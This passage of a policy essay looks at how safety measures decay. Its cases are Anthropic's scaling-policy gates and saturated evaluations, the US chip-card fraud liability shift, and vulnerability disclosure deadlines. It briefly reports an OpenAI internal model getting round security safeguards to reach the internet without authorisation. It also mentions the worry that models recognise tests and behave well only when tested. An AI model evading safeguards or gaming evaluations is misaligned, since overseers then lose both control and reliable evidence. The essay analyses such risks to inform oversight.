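The duty to explain changes also doesn't address decay, because a classifier becomes less effective as attackers improve, even if the company changes nothing and so has no decision to explain. Anthropic now plans to publish a risk report every three to six months, covering its safeguards and its models' abilities. These reports could reveal decay if they included results against newly invented attacks.

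Anthropic has drafted something close to a test for when to retire a cybersecurity safeguard. Its proposed scale for rating jailbreaks measures how far a jailbreak would take attackers beyond the tools they already have. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw just before then would have been severe, but today it would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw. By the same reasoning, a classifier that stops a model from finding Log4Shell no longer protects anybody. Biology is harder to judge this way. A developer can run a scanner to see what attackers could do without its model, but finding out what a would-be bioweapon maker could do takes long laboratory trials, and Anthropic found that more powerful models were already available by the time such studies finished.

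## Tests that decide whether a model may be released

Anthropic built its classifiers because its safety policy tied stronger safeguards to test results. Tests used this way are evaluation gates. A gate doesn't block attacks itself, so one that stops working does harm indirectly. The developer may release a dangerous model without the safeguards it needs because the test results didn't show that it needed them.

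This makes release tests more like password expiry than like the unpatched Apache servers, because a saturated test can't be fixed with a patch. The developer is usually the first to notice the saturation, so the fairest way to measure remediation lag is from the date the developer recognised the problem.

### How a gate works

A gate is an if-then promise. The developer describes a dangerous capability and the safeguards that a model with that capability would need, then tests each new model. If a model seems to have the capability, the developer does not go further until it has added the safeguards.

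Anthropic was the first company to publish such a policy, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund of the AI policy institute GovAI. The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) took effect on 19 September 2023 and sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, for instance, would need ASL-3 safeguards, which cover both misuse of the model and theft of its weights. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it knew more about what models at those levels could do.

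People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can still agree on what to do if it does, and a promise is easy to make while the danger is years away. Anthropic also hoped the policy would motivate its staff to finish safeguards in time, and that a model crossing a threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act.

### Repairs in the first year

Anthropic reviewed its compliance after a year and replaced the policy with version 2.0 in October 2024. It admitted that its latest round of tests had finished three days after the three-month deadline, and extended the interval to six months on the grounds that rushing makes tests worse. That is a reasonable concern, but a three-day delay is weak evidence that the interval had to double, and models can improve more between tests when the interval is longer.

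Anthropic's policy also named placeholder tasks for testing whether a model could work autonomously. Staff replaced them with what they considered a stronger test of the same ability while the policy still named the old tasks. On one reading of the policy, they should have amended it first. Companies that kept password expiry had the opposite problem, because they followed a written rule after the reasons for it had gone. If Anthropic's staff had followed the strict reading, they would have kept running a weaker test until the policy changed.

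The review found a more worrying fault in some of Anthropic's tests of dangerous abilities. Staff had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or make several attempts and keep the best. A low score on these tests is the reassuring result, so a tester who doesn't get the best out of a model makes it look safer than it is. Anthropic thought the omissions were unlikely to have hidden much.

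The policy has changed often since then. Anthropic's list of versions, as it stood in July 2026, ended with 3.3.

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First policy |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Six-month test interval |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes; AI-research threshold split in two |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
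| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Complete rewrite |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | AI-research threshold clarified |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | An oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can request outside reviews |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Threshold for new chemical and biological weapons revised |

### When models began to pass the biology tests

The rewrite in version 3.0 came partly from trouble with the biology tests. By February 2026 Anthropic's models knew enough biology to pass most of the tests that staff could run quickly, so the company could no longer use low scores as a good argument that a model was safe. But high scores didn't show that a model was dangerous, because answering questions about biology is much easier than making a weapon. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity".

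Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance (p) that a new model could really help someone make a weapon. A dangerous model scores high 99% of the time (a), and a harmless one scores high with probability f. After a high score, the chance that the model is dangerous is

pa / (pa + (1 − p)f)

When the test is new, few harmless models do well on it. Later most of them do.

| | New test | Saturated test |
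|---|---|---|
| Harmless models that score high (f) | 10% | 95% |
| Chance of danger after a high score | 71% | 21% |
| Chance of danger after a low score | 0.3% | 4.8% |
| How often a model scores low | 72% | 4% |

A high score on the saturated test moves the developer's estimate only from 20% to 21%.

The gate's value depends on whether any result would change what the developer does. Suppose safeguards cost $10 million and would prevent all the harm from a dangerous model, which would otherwise average $500 million. As with patching, the safeguards are worth their cost if the chance of danger is above 10/500, or 2%. A low score on the new test brings the chance below 2%, so the developer can skip the safeguards and save the money. On the saturated test, even a low score leaves the chance at 4.8%, so the developer should add the safeguards whatever the result.

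If the safeguards cost $200 million, they are worthwhile only if the estimate is above 40%. The new test can raise the estimate that high, but the saturated test can't, so a developer relying on the saturated test would never add them. In both cases the saturated test doesn't affect the decision, which depends only on the cost and on what the developer believed beforehand.

Anthropic switched to ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution in May 2025 and later said that the cost had been reasonable. Taking the same precaution at higher levels looks more expensive. Anthropic cites a report by the research institute RAND that describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

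Anthropic also supported a laboratory trial, but stronger models had come out before such studies finished. A slow trial can still confirm that a danger threshold has been crossed, because if an old model gave people a lot of help, its stronger successors almost certainly would too. But if the old model gave little help, the trial is only weak evidence that newer models are still below the threshold.

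AI research was a problem as well as biology. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower of its two AI-research thresholds, the ability to do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. It added that this ability was getting harder to rule out with confidence, and that doing so required more subjective judgement than it would like.

### How many tests are saturated

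*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) examined 60 benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing language models. It measured saturation from the scores of the top models, using the index

S = exp(−R²)

where R is a scaled measure of how far apart the top scores are. If the top models all score the same, R is 0 and S is 1. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), which reuses the index, explains that it is based on the top five models and that saturation is "high" from 0.7 and "very high" from 0.9. These cut-offs correspond to an R of about 0.60 and 0.32.

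*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reports high or very high saturation on 29 of 60 benchmarks, including 14 where it was very high. Age made little difference. About 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, and with so few benchmarks that gap could easily be chance. Replacing an old test with a new one may therefore not help for long. Tests put together by experts held up better than others of a similar age.

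The index shows whether a test can still rank the leading models, whereas a gate compares one model with a fixed threshold, so these figures don't mean that half of all gates have failed. If the top five models all score 40% on a test where danger begins at 90%, the test can't rank them but still gives good evidence that none is dangerous. Anthropic's biology tests had a worse problem, because the models' scores were no longer low enough to be reassuring.

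Harder tests have their own weaknesses. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis et al., 2026) points out that benchmarks can make a model look more capable than it is, because developers can train for any task that is precise enough to grade automatically. Benchmarks can also make a model look less capable than it is, when an agent fails because of a login check or a badly designed button. Underestimating a model is the more serious error in a release test, because it could let a dangerous model pass. The paper suggests also giving models a few long, realistic tasks and closely examining what they do.

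In one experiment, an AI agent built a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store. It needed one avoidable intervention from a person, after losing track of where it had stored some login details. The run cost about $1,000, almost all of it spent on checking whether Apple had finished its review. One success like this is good evidence that an agent can do something, but one failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, so this kind of test is better for raising an alarm than for clearing a model for release.

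### Who keeps the tests up to date

Somebody has to notice that a test is out of date and replace it. Between November 2025 and January 2026, Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed five people who had built safety benchmarks (*Between Rigor and Reality*, 2026). All five knew that benchmarks go out of date, for example because the questions leak into training data or because every model ends up doing well. Only one regularly updated his, and he estimated an expiry date for each dataset he published. The other four had not updated theirs since publication and had no plans to.

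The developers had little reason to maintain their benchmarks. One had meant to but never found out whether anyone was using his. Another needed new data that was hard to get. Software developers can warn users that a version is no longer supported, but Li and colleagues found no equivalent for benchmarks, so people go on citing and reusing old ones. Developers neglect maintenance because it takes time and benefits people they may never hear from, not because they are unaware of the problem or have decided that the old test is good enough.

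The sample is tiny and came largely from the researchers' own contacts. It also covered subjects such as bias and mental health, not weapons. Participants from industry said their companies relied on internal tests, which change constantly and draw on user logs and on staff who act as attackers. An outdated public benchmark may therefore do less harm inside a company than outside it, where people lack access to the internal tests.

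### What Anthropic put in place of the gates

The 2026 rewrite split the old policy in two. One part lists what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do, such as keeping ASL-3 protections for models that reach its weapons thresholds. The other describes what the whole industry would have to do to keep the risk low. Some of the stricter safeguards Anthropic had promised for its own future models, including protection against theft by states, moved into this second part.

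The rewrite also introduced regular Risk Reports. Unlike a gate, which gives a yes or no, a Risk Report makes an argument about how large the risk is and why the company is going ahead. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight claims about misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. It says that severe misalignment is "very unlikely" to pervade a model's behaviour unnoticed, but that if it did, safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to limit the harm. It also lists ways the argument could be wrong, for example if models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

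A Risk Report describes uncertain evidence better than a pass or fail result does, but it is harder to enforce because no particular sentence in it obliges anyone to stop. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic sets its own goals, assesses its own progress and mostly decides what to redact, and that independent review is required only in narrow circumstances.

The third new document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, contains goals that are public but not binding. One was to find jailbreaks in the biological and chemical weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in Anthropic's bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that an automated system achieved this in October, almost three months early. Another goal, met by April, was only to launch some ambitious security research projects, so it could be met even if the projects produced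 nothing. Anthropic then replaced it with more detailed goals.

### Whether promises should be easy to change

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had been pushing for it for about a year. He said the old commitments distorted Anthropic's work every day. The policy called for a pause or a slowdown if staff declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. He thought either would hurt the company badly and do the public little good. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models were below the thresholds or that safeguards were on track, although he did not think Anthropic had made an unreasonable judgement.

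Karnofsky also thought the goals were badly chosen. He considered ASL-3 protection against jailbreaks difficult but possible. People understood ASL-4 and above to require defending the model's weights against state-backed thieves, perhaps within two years, and he saw no way to do that without nearly stopping development. Staff could try projects that were unlikely to succeed, or improve security gradually and hope that the requirement would not apply soon.

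He was frustrated that outsiders treated any loosening of the policy as dishonourable, whatever the reason, though he accepted that Anthropic shared responsibility for the impression that it had bound itself to the policy. He wanted outsiders to ask whether each change was a good one. If companies are afraid to admit mistakes, he argued, bad policies will be as hard to change as good ones. A manager who wants to abolish password expiry faces a similar problem.

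Critics want commitments to be hard to change because they expect a company's judgement to be worst when a promise becomes expensive to keep. A developer that can revise its policy at will can usually find a respectable reason to do it. Williams and Freund note that breaking a promise to pause would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps regulators, whereas a company that admits high risk in a report and defends the release anyway will not get the same reaction. They also worry that other companies will copy the looser commitments without publishing the new reports.

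Williams and Freund's view of the rewrite was rather negative at first but became more positive. They had never thought it likely that Anthropic would pause, and the old policy had an escape clause. In version 1.0 this covered only an "extreme emergency", but version 2.0 widened it to cases where a rival was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. They prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company would not keep, but would still have liked more firm commitments, such as minimum staffing for the safety goals or a board vote before the release of very capable models.

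I don't fully accept either case. If Anthropic was never going to pause, dropping the promise lost less than the critics think. But Karnofsky says the promise put staff under enormous pressure, and it could hardly have done that if nobody believed it, which suggests that it had some effect.

### Telling repair from retreat

One way to judge a change is to look for a situation in which the old text would have required the developer to do something burdensome and the new text would not. If there is no such situation, the change is a repair. Otherwise, the judgement depends on what the developer has learned about the old duty. Evidence that the duty did not reduce risk supports calling the change a repair, but evidence that it was burdensome does not. A change made just before a duty falls due deserves more suspicion.

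| Change | Duty that disappeared | Reason or replacement | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| New autonomy tasks, 2024 | None | A stronger test of the same ability | Repair |
| Test interval doubled, 2024 | Half the scheduled rounds of tests | Rushed tests were worse | Partly repair |
| Insiders left out of ASL-3 security, 2025 | Stopping some skilled employees from stealing weights | Described as a minor revision | Retreat |
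| Lower AI-research threshold dropped, 2026 | A written case that misalignment risks were under control | Risk Reports cover some of the same ground | Mostly retreat |
| Promise to pause dropped, 2026 | Stopping when safeguards were inadequate | Rivals would carry on | Retreat |

Two of these changes look worse because of their timing. Anthropic narrowed the security standard in the same month it first put ASL-3 into effect. It dropped the lower AI-research threshold two weeks after saying it was getting harder to show that its models were below that threshold.

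A developer can be right to weaken or drop a commitment. Keeping a commitment on paper protects nobody if it is impossible to meet, or if one company's pause would only let a less careful rival take the lead. But the change should count as a loss of protection that the developer has to justify, and a longer report does not make up for that loss.

Clarifications can be hard to classify. Version 3.1 explained that the remaining AI-research threshold meant AI doubling the pace of progress in AI capabilities, not doubling the productivity of researchers. Anthropic says it had always meant this. Researchers could become twice as productive without doubling the pace of progress if they had too little computing power. Anyone who had thought the threshold referred to productivity would therefore see the bar as higher than before.

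### A threshold crossed on a forecast

Anthropic had to apply that threshold within the year. In early November 2026, while preparing to sell shares to the public, it told investors in a filing that it might soon cross the threshold. In the same filing, it admitted that it had previously failed to notice such an acceleration until after it had happened, according to Ghosts in the Machine's news briefing *Anthropic* (2026). On 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it based the decision on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

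Using a forecast is a sensible answer to the problem with the laboratory trial. If measurements always arrive late, a developer that waits for them will cross every threshold without knowing. The declaration also fits Karnofsky's prediction that a company would be more candid once candour did not force it to stop. It fits the critics' view just as well, because Anthropic declared the threshold crossed only after greatly reducing what crossing it would require. Under the new policy, crossing it commits the company mainly to pursuing the relevant goals in its Roadmap.

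On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off training its next model until at least January. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the delay was for at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment, and that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to that work. Some reports, such as *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), described it as a pause on releases. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision.

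The policy allowed this delay but no longer committed Anthropic to it, so the delay is some evidence for Karnofsky's view that a company can act responsibly without binding itself. Anthropic was also under unusual pressure. More than 100 people had protested outside its offices on the day its shares began trading, and a coalition of critics had just declared that the company was not a safe AI lab. The shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, so investors did not punish the delay. They might react differently to a pause lasting years, which Karnofsky feared the old policy would require.

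Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). A waiting period can't become saturated as a test can, but somebody still has to decide which models it applies to. Amodei wants a longer wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. He calls a complete halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

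### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted policies broadly like Anthropic's within months of its first version, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies in all that have followed Anthropic. Their release tests have the same problem in biology, because a quick test that every leading model passes is no more informative for Google than for Anthropic.

Anthropic described its delay as a precaution, but Lotz reports that OpenAI put off training its most powerful models in September 2026 after an internal model got round security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. An incident like this is clearer evidence than a high score on a biology test, because the model has done something the safeguards were meant to prevent. But this evidence comes only after a safeguard has failed, and a gate is supposed to give warning earlier.

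Tests of how a model behaves might give an earlier warning of this kind of fault. Tests of what a model knows saturate as models improve, because a more capable model will nearly always know more biology. A more capable model can still be dishonest or ignore its instructions, so it can still fail a behavioural test. But behavioural tests can also stop working if models learn to recognise them and behave well only during tests.

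OpenAI had its own reasons to act, apart from any danger to the public. A model that gets round a company's security threatens the company itself, and customers don't want an agent that does things they never authorised. Hardly any customer would notice if a model could provide dangerous information about viruses. OpenAI has acknowledged that slowing down is a competitive disadvantage, so the delay is some evidence that a developer will accept that disadvantage when a fault also threatens its own business. It is weaker evidence that a developer would hold back a model that was dangerous only to other people.

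## Magnetic-stripe payment cards and the shift of fraud liability

Unlike OpenAI, which had its own business to protect when it delayed training, US shops used to lose little when criminals copied payment cards. Banks paid for most of the fraud. In October 2015, card networks such as Visa and Mastercard, which pass payments between shops and banks, began making shops pay for it if they had not upgraded to chip-card readers.

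The magnetic stripe was a weak safeguard, and the chip was a proven replacement. The United Kingdom began moving to chips in 2002 and had nearly finished by 2006. Counting from 2002, when the card industry could see a working alternative, the US took 13 years to bring in its fraud liability rule. It took 20 years for chips to be used in nearly 90% of in-person credit and ordinary debit card payments there.

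### Why a stripe is easy to copy

A magnetic stripe gives the shop's terminal the same card details at every payment. A thief can read those details once, for instance with a skimmer (a device hidden in a card reader), and write them onto another card that the terminal can't distinguish from the original.

A chip produces a new code for each payment, so a code stolen from one payment can't be used for the next. The Kansas City Fed, a regional arm of the US central bank, considers copying or reusing this information "virtually impossible".

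### Why neither side went first

As with MD5 certificates, upgrading alone achieved little, because banks and shops both had to switch. Until shortly before the rule changed, US banks issued stripe cards almost exclusively, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The EMV Chip Card Transition* (2015). (EMV, the chip standard, stands for Europay, Mastercard and Visa.)

Suppose copied cards cause $100,000 of fraud a year at a chain of shops. Chip cards would cost the bank $30,000 a year and new terminals would cost the chain $60,000. If both upgrade, the fraud stops. Under the old rule, the bank bore the loss from copied cards whether or not the chain upgraded.

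| Who upgrades | Old rule: bank's cost | Old rule: chain's cost | New rule: bank's cost | New rule: chain's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 | $0 |
| Bank only | $130,000 | $0 | $30,000 | $100,000 |
| Chain only | $100,000 | $60,000 | $100,000 | $60,000 |
| Both | $30,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |

Under the old rule, the chain is always better off keeping its old terminals, so the bank gains nothing by issuing chip cards. Neither upgrades, although upgrading together would cut their combined cost from $100,000 to $90,000.

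Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas (2018), in *The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States*, describe the new rule that took effect on 1 October 2015. The shop bore the loss from a copied card if the bank had issued a chip card and the shop could not read the chip. If both had upgraded, or neither had, the bank generally still paid. The bank in the example now saves $70,000 by issuing chips, whatever the chain does. Once the bank has issued them, the chain saves $40,000 by buying terminals.

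In the cost model for patching, the liability shift raises L, the firm's own loss, and it can raise L too far. If the terminals cost $90,000, the chain would still buy them, and the two companies would together spend $120,000 to prevent $100,000 of fraud. In the original example, the chain still ends up $60,000 a year worse off, so shops had reason to resent the rule even where it saved money overall.

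The American delay had causes besides incentives. US rules require every debit card to work on at least two unaffiliated networks, but Visa and Mastercard held the rights to the chip technology. They began reaching agreements with rival debit networks only in February 2014, more than two years after the first network announced its chip plans.

### How quickly shops switched

Chips' share of in-person card spending rose from 3.2% in 2015 to 26.4% in 2016, according to the Federal Reserve report *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (Gerdes, Greene and Liu, 2018). Visa counted 392,000 US shop locations accepting chips in September 2015 and 3.7 million in June 2019.

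Hayashi and colleagues collected data from companies that process card payments for shops. The figures below show the shops' own fraud losses on magnetic-stripe payments in the first year of the new rule.

| Type of business | Share of in-person spending by chip | Loss per $10,000 paid by stripe |
|---|---|---|
| Grocery, food and drug stores | 46% | $12.56 |
| Department, big-box and clothing stores | 32% | $25.43 |
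| Airlines, hotels and car rental | 18% | $8.96 |
| Restaurants and bars | 13% | $2.99 |
| Petrol stations | 1% | $5.29 |

Shops lost about two cents per $10,000 of chip payments. The businesses with the largest losses from stripe payments had mostly gone furthest in switching to chips, whereas Apache users with more to lose were no quicker to patch. One likely reason is that shops could see how much their old terminals were costing them. When a customer reports a fraudulent payment, the bank can take the money back from the shop through a chargeback. A manager who leaves a web server unpatched usually faces no similar charge.

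Grocers lost less than department stores and still switched faster, so losses do not fully explain how quickly retailers switched. Large chains may also have had an advantage, because payment processors had to certify each new terminal before it could accept chip cards and may have dealt with their biggest customers first.

### What happened to counterfeit fraud

Gerdes and colleagues found that fraud with copied cards fell from $3.05 billion in 2015 to $2.62 billion in 2016, a drop of 14%. They caution that two years of data support only limited conclusions. Visa (2019) reported falls of 62% across all US shops and 87% at those that had fully upgraded, between September 2015 and March 2019. Visa had an interest in showing that chips worked, and the 87% figure partly reflects thieves moving to shops that were easier to defraud.

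Later debit card data are less encouraging. The table shows counterfeit fraud per $10,000 of in-person spending, with separate figures for networks such as Visa and Mastercard, which traditionally relied on signatures, and for the smaller debit networks that traditionally use a PIN.

| Year | Visa, Mastercard and similar | PIN networks |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $9.00 | $3.20 |
| 2017 | $6.60 | $4.40 |
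| 2021 | $9.10 | $1.70 |
| 2023 | $8.00 | $2.20 |

On the larger networks, the rate fell at first but had returned to its old level by 2021. That year, the rate for credit and debit cards together was around 10 cents in Australia and France. Visa's figures do not directly contradict these, because they include credit cards, count dollars and stop in early 2019.

The stripe may explain part of the rebound. American cards still had one, and many terminals would read it if the chip failed. Criminals therefore put stolen details on the stripes of cards with deliberately damaged chips. The bank generally bears the loss when a chip terminal falls back to the stripe, so the new rule gave shops with chip terminals little reason to refuse these payments.

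Many countries made chip cards more effective by also requiring a PIN, which makes a stolen card harder to use. In the US, credit cards and many debit payments needed only a signature, and the networks dropped even that requirement in 2018. Fraud with lost or stolen debit cards on the larger networks almost tripled between 2015 and 2021, from $1.60 to $4.50 per $10,000.

### Petrol pumps as a comparison

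The networks gave petrol stations more time because pumps are expensive to replace. The original deadline was 1 October 2017, according to *Retail Fueling Industry Prepares for EMV Liability Shift* by NACS, the convenience stores' trade association. In December 2016, Krebs on Security reported that Visa had moved the deadline to 1 October 2020 and that banks were bearing most of the losses from skimming at pumps. Visa (2020) then postponed the deadline to 17 April 2021 because of the pandemic.

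Many stations therefore had new terminals at the till and old ones outside. Visa's *Time to Upgrade to EMV® at the Pump*, published before the 2020 deadline, compares the two.

| | Payments by chip | Change in counterfeit fraud over a year |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the shop | 84% | −46% (upgraded stations) |
| At the pump | 6% | +36% |

The comparison is useful because the same owners ran both and had the same information about stripes. Retail data breaches had raised concern about card security, which might have sped up the switch in shops even without a new rule. But station owners would have heard about the breaches too.

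The shift in fraud liability does not separate the effect of liability from the effect of cost, because the card networks postponed the deadline where upgrading was hardest. Fortune (2020) put the cost to fuel retailers at more than $3.9 billion, or roughly $32,000 for each of the 122,000 or so US shops selling fuel. NACS expected counterfeit fraud at pumps to reach $451 million in 2020, or about $3,700 per shop. Seven years of fraud at that rate would cost the average shop around $26,000, less than the upgrade. But if half the shops upgraded and thieves moved to the rest, the cost to each shop that had not upgraded would double to about $52,000. It therefore makes sense for a shop to wait until enough competitors have upgraded.

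Some owners could not have upgraded in time anyway. In a survey by the industry's technology group, Conexxus (2020), 30% of those who had not finished upgrading cited a lack of software and 27% were waiting for certification. Only 55 companies answered, and three of them owned most of the sites in the survey.

Chip use rose quickly around the final deadline. PaymentsJournal cites a survey by a payment-software company in which 48% of fuel merchants expected to be ready by that date. By December 2021, 75% of Mastercard's pump payments used a chip, according to an article from NACS (2022) sponsored by an equipment seller. The rise makes it more likely that liability mattered, but the missing software was also becoming available during those years. A rule that exposes owners to losses may work only once they can buy the equipment.

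The comparison is weaker evidence about fraud, because thieves could move from shops to pumps. Petrol stations' own fraud losses rose from $1.31 to $5.29 per $10,000 after October 2015, although the rule did not yet cover pumps. Some of this increase may have come from sales inside the stations, but Hayashi and colleagues suspect that criminals were exploiting magnetic stripes more heavily while they still could. If thieves did move to the pumps, some of the fraud that disappeared from shops was not prevented, and the gap between shops and pumps overstates the effect of chips.

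Chargebacks to fuel retailers nearly tripled between January and May 2021, according to a consultancy's analysis that Kress reports in a trade magazine. Fraud did not necessarily triple, because banks also use chargebacks to pass on losses they would previously have borne themselves.

### Who paid for the fraud that remained

Some fraud also moved online, where a chip does not help. Gerdes and colleagues found that remote fraud grew from $3.40 billion in 2015 to $4.57 billion in 2016, more than offsetting the fall in shop fraud. About a third of that growth came from people spending more online.

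The rest may not all be due to chips either. Hayashi (2025), in *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States After the Migration to Chip*, found no surge in the online fraud rate for debit cards. On the larger networks, the rate rose by more than $2 per $10,000 in the two years before the rule and by slightly less in the two years after.

Small shops also complained, because some had bought terminals but were still waiting for certification when the rule took effect, so they paid for fraud as if they had done nothing. Visa responded by stopping chargebacks for counterfeit payments under $25 from July 2016 and capping the rest at ten per account from that October. Both limits ran until April 2018.

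The Federal Reserve's *2023 Interchange Fee Revenue, Covered Issuer Costs, and Covered Issuer and Merchant* (2025) shows who bore the losses from all kinds of debit card fraud at large banks.

| | 2011 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | 59.8% | 28.3% |
| Shops | 38.3% | 49.9% |
| Cardholders | under 1.8% | 21.8% |

Much of the increase for shops reflects the growth of online shopping, where they usually paid for fraud already. The increase for cardholders is more surprising, because the 2015 rule did not change what they owed. The Kansas City Fed suggests that banks may have become stricter about refunds or customers slower to report fraud, but the cause is unknown. If banks became stricter, they moved part of the cost to cardholders, who had no terminals to upgrade.

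### What a liability shift for AI would need

Under the card rule, a shop could keep its old terminal for as long as it was willing to pay for the fraud. The rule did not ban stripes, and nobody was fined for keeping them. EMV Connection's industry guide, *What is the fraud liability shift and when is it?*, says the approach "is not a mandate".

Shifting liability can work for AI only if someone can trace a harm to a missing safeguard. A disputed card payment comes with a record of the amount, the shop and whether the terminal read the chip. Chatbot misuse can be harder to trace, because the user may have asked several models and combined their answers with a textbook. When an AI agent makes purchases or changes files, the company running it can log each action, which makes any harm easier to trace.

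Developers would also have to agree on what counts as the better safeguard. The chip was a single standard that stayed useful for years, whereas a classifier can become outdated as soon as attackers find a new method. A contract that named a particular classifier could keep it in use too long, as some customers' contracts have done with password expiry. A safer contract would specify a result, such as blocking a given share of newly invented attacks in an outside test.

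The party that pays must also be able to upgrade. A developer can upgrade a model on its own servers, but not copies that people have downloaded. Business customers that stay on an old model are more like the shops, because they can switch to a newer one. OpenAI could, for example, set a date after which a company still using o3 bears any loss that a newer model's safeguards would have prevented. Like the petrol stations, those companies would need enough time to test the replacement.

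An insurance contract could work the same way if the insurer charged a developer a higher premium, or withdrew its cover, for lacking an agreed safeguard. For rare disasters, a higher premium would work better than waiting for a loss, because the developer would have to pay it regularly. A policy that excluded every AI-related loss would treat all developers the same, whether or not their safeguards were outdated.

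The card networks also had the advantage that banks and shops had both accepted their rules. The liability shift only moved losses from one member to another. Many people who could be harmed by a misused AI model have no contract with its developer, so private rules cannot make the developer bear their losses. That would take legislation or successful lawsuits.

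## Disclosure deadlines for software flaws and AI flaws

The card networks could make shops pay for fraud because the shops had agreed to their rules. Someone who finds a flaw in a company's software usually has no agreement with that company, but can still pressure it by setting a disclosure deadline. This is a date after which the finder publishes the flaw, even if it hasn't been fixed.

Most research on these deadlines concerns useful software with known holes, not protections known to be useless. The deadline period normally starts when the vendor (the company or volunteer project that maintains the software) receives a private report. In the Apache research, most of the exposure remained after a fix existed, so a deadline for vendors addresses only the delay before the fix.

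### How coordinated disclosure works

In coordinated disclosure, the finder sends the vendor a private report that describes the flaw and how to trigger it. The vendor checks that the flaw is real, writes and tests a fix, and releases a new version. The finder or the vendor then publishes the details, so that users know why they should update. A coordinator such as CERT/CC can pass messages between them, which helps most when one flaw affects many vendors' products.

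Without a time limit, a vendor could keep the finder waiting for years. Three well-known organisations set different limits.

| Organisation | What it does | Time to fix |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | Coordinates reports between finders and vendors | 45 days |
| Google's Project Zero | Looks for flaws in widely used software | 90 days |
| Zero Day Initiative | Buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors | 120 days |

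Under Google Project Zero's policy (2019), if a vendor releases a fix on day 40, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the flaw's details, so that users have time to install the fix. If there is no fix by day 90, the team publishes the details that day.

In July 2025, Google Project Zero also began to announce each report within about a week of sending it. The announcement names the vendor and product and gives the report date and the deadline, but no technical details (Willis, 2025). For example, the team's *Reporting Transparency* lists a flaw in Apple's macOS that the team reported on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027. Companies that build on the product then know to expect a fix, while attackers learn little they can use.

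None of these arrangements binds attackers. CERT/CC warns in its guide to disclosure that a finder and a vendor who have agreed on a date often act as if their agreement bound everyone, although someone else may find the flaw first.

### Whether publication speeds up repair

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) tested whether vendors fix a flaw sooner once it is public. They combined records from CERT/CC, which usually told vendors privately first, with records from SecurityFocus, a website where people often published flaws straight away. Like the Apache researchers, they estimated a hazard, here the chance that a vendor with no patch yet will release one at a given moment. Publication multiplied this chance by nearly two and a half.

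If that chance were the same every day, waiting times would shrink in proportion, so a median wait of 100 days would fall to about 42. The actual reduction depends on how long vendors would otherwise have taken. An earlier version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006), estimated that immediate publication led vendors to release patches almost 29 days sooner, while later papers quote 35 days.

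Factors other than pressure also affected how quickly vendors released patches. In the 2006 version, vendors patched flaws faster when CERT/CC had handled them, possibly because it had good contacts at the vendors and its analysis helped them. Open-source projects released patches faster than companies that kept their code secret.

These data are observational, and finders do not choose at random which flaws to publish. A simple survival curve on the blog Shape of Code (2016), based on data the researchers had released for 2001 to 2003, contradicted the popular belief that publicity makes vendors fix flaws faster, possibly because finders report the most serious flaws privately and vendors also fix those first. A simple curve would then make private reporting look better at speeding up fixes than it is. The estimated effect therefore depends on how well the researchers adjusted for such differences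 between flaws.

The study also measures the effect of publication itself, whereas a deadline works mostly through the threat of publication. A vendor that releases a patch on day 85 never faces a public flaw it hasn't fixed. The finding helps explain why the threat might work, since vendors evidently dislike that situation enough to hurry. But to measure the effect of a deadline, researchers would need to compare reports that had one with similar reports that did not.

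### How many flaws vendors fix

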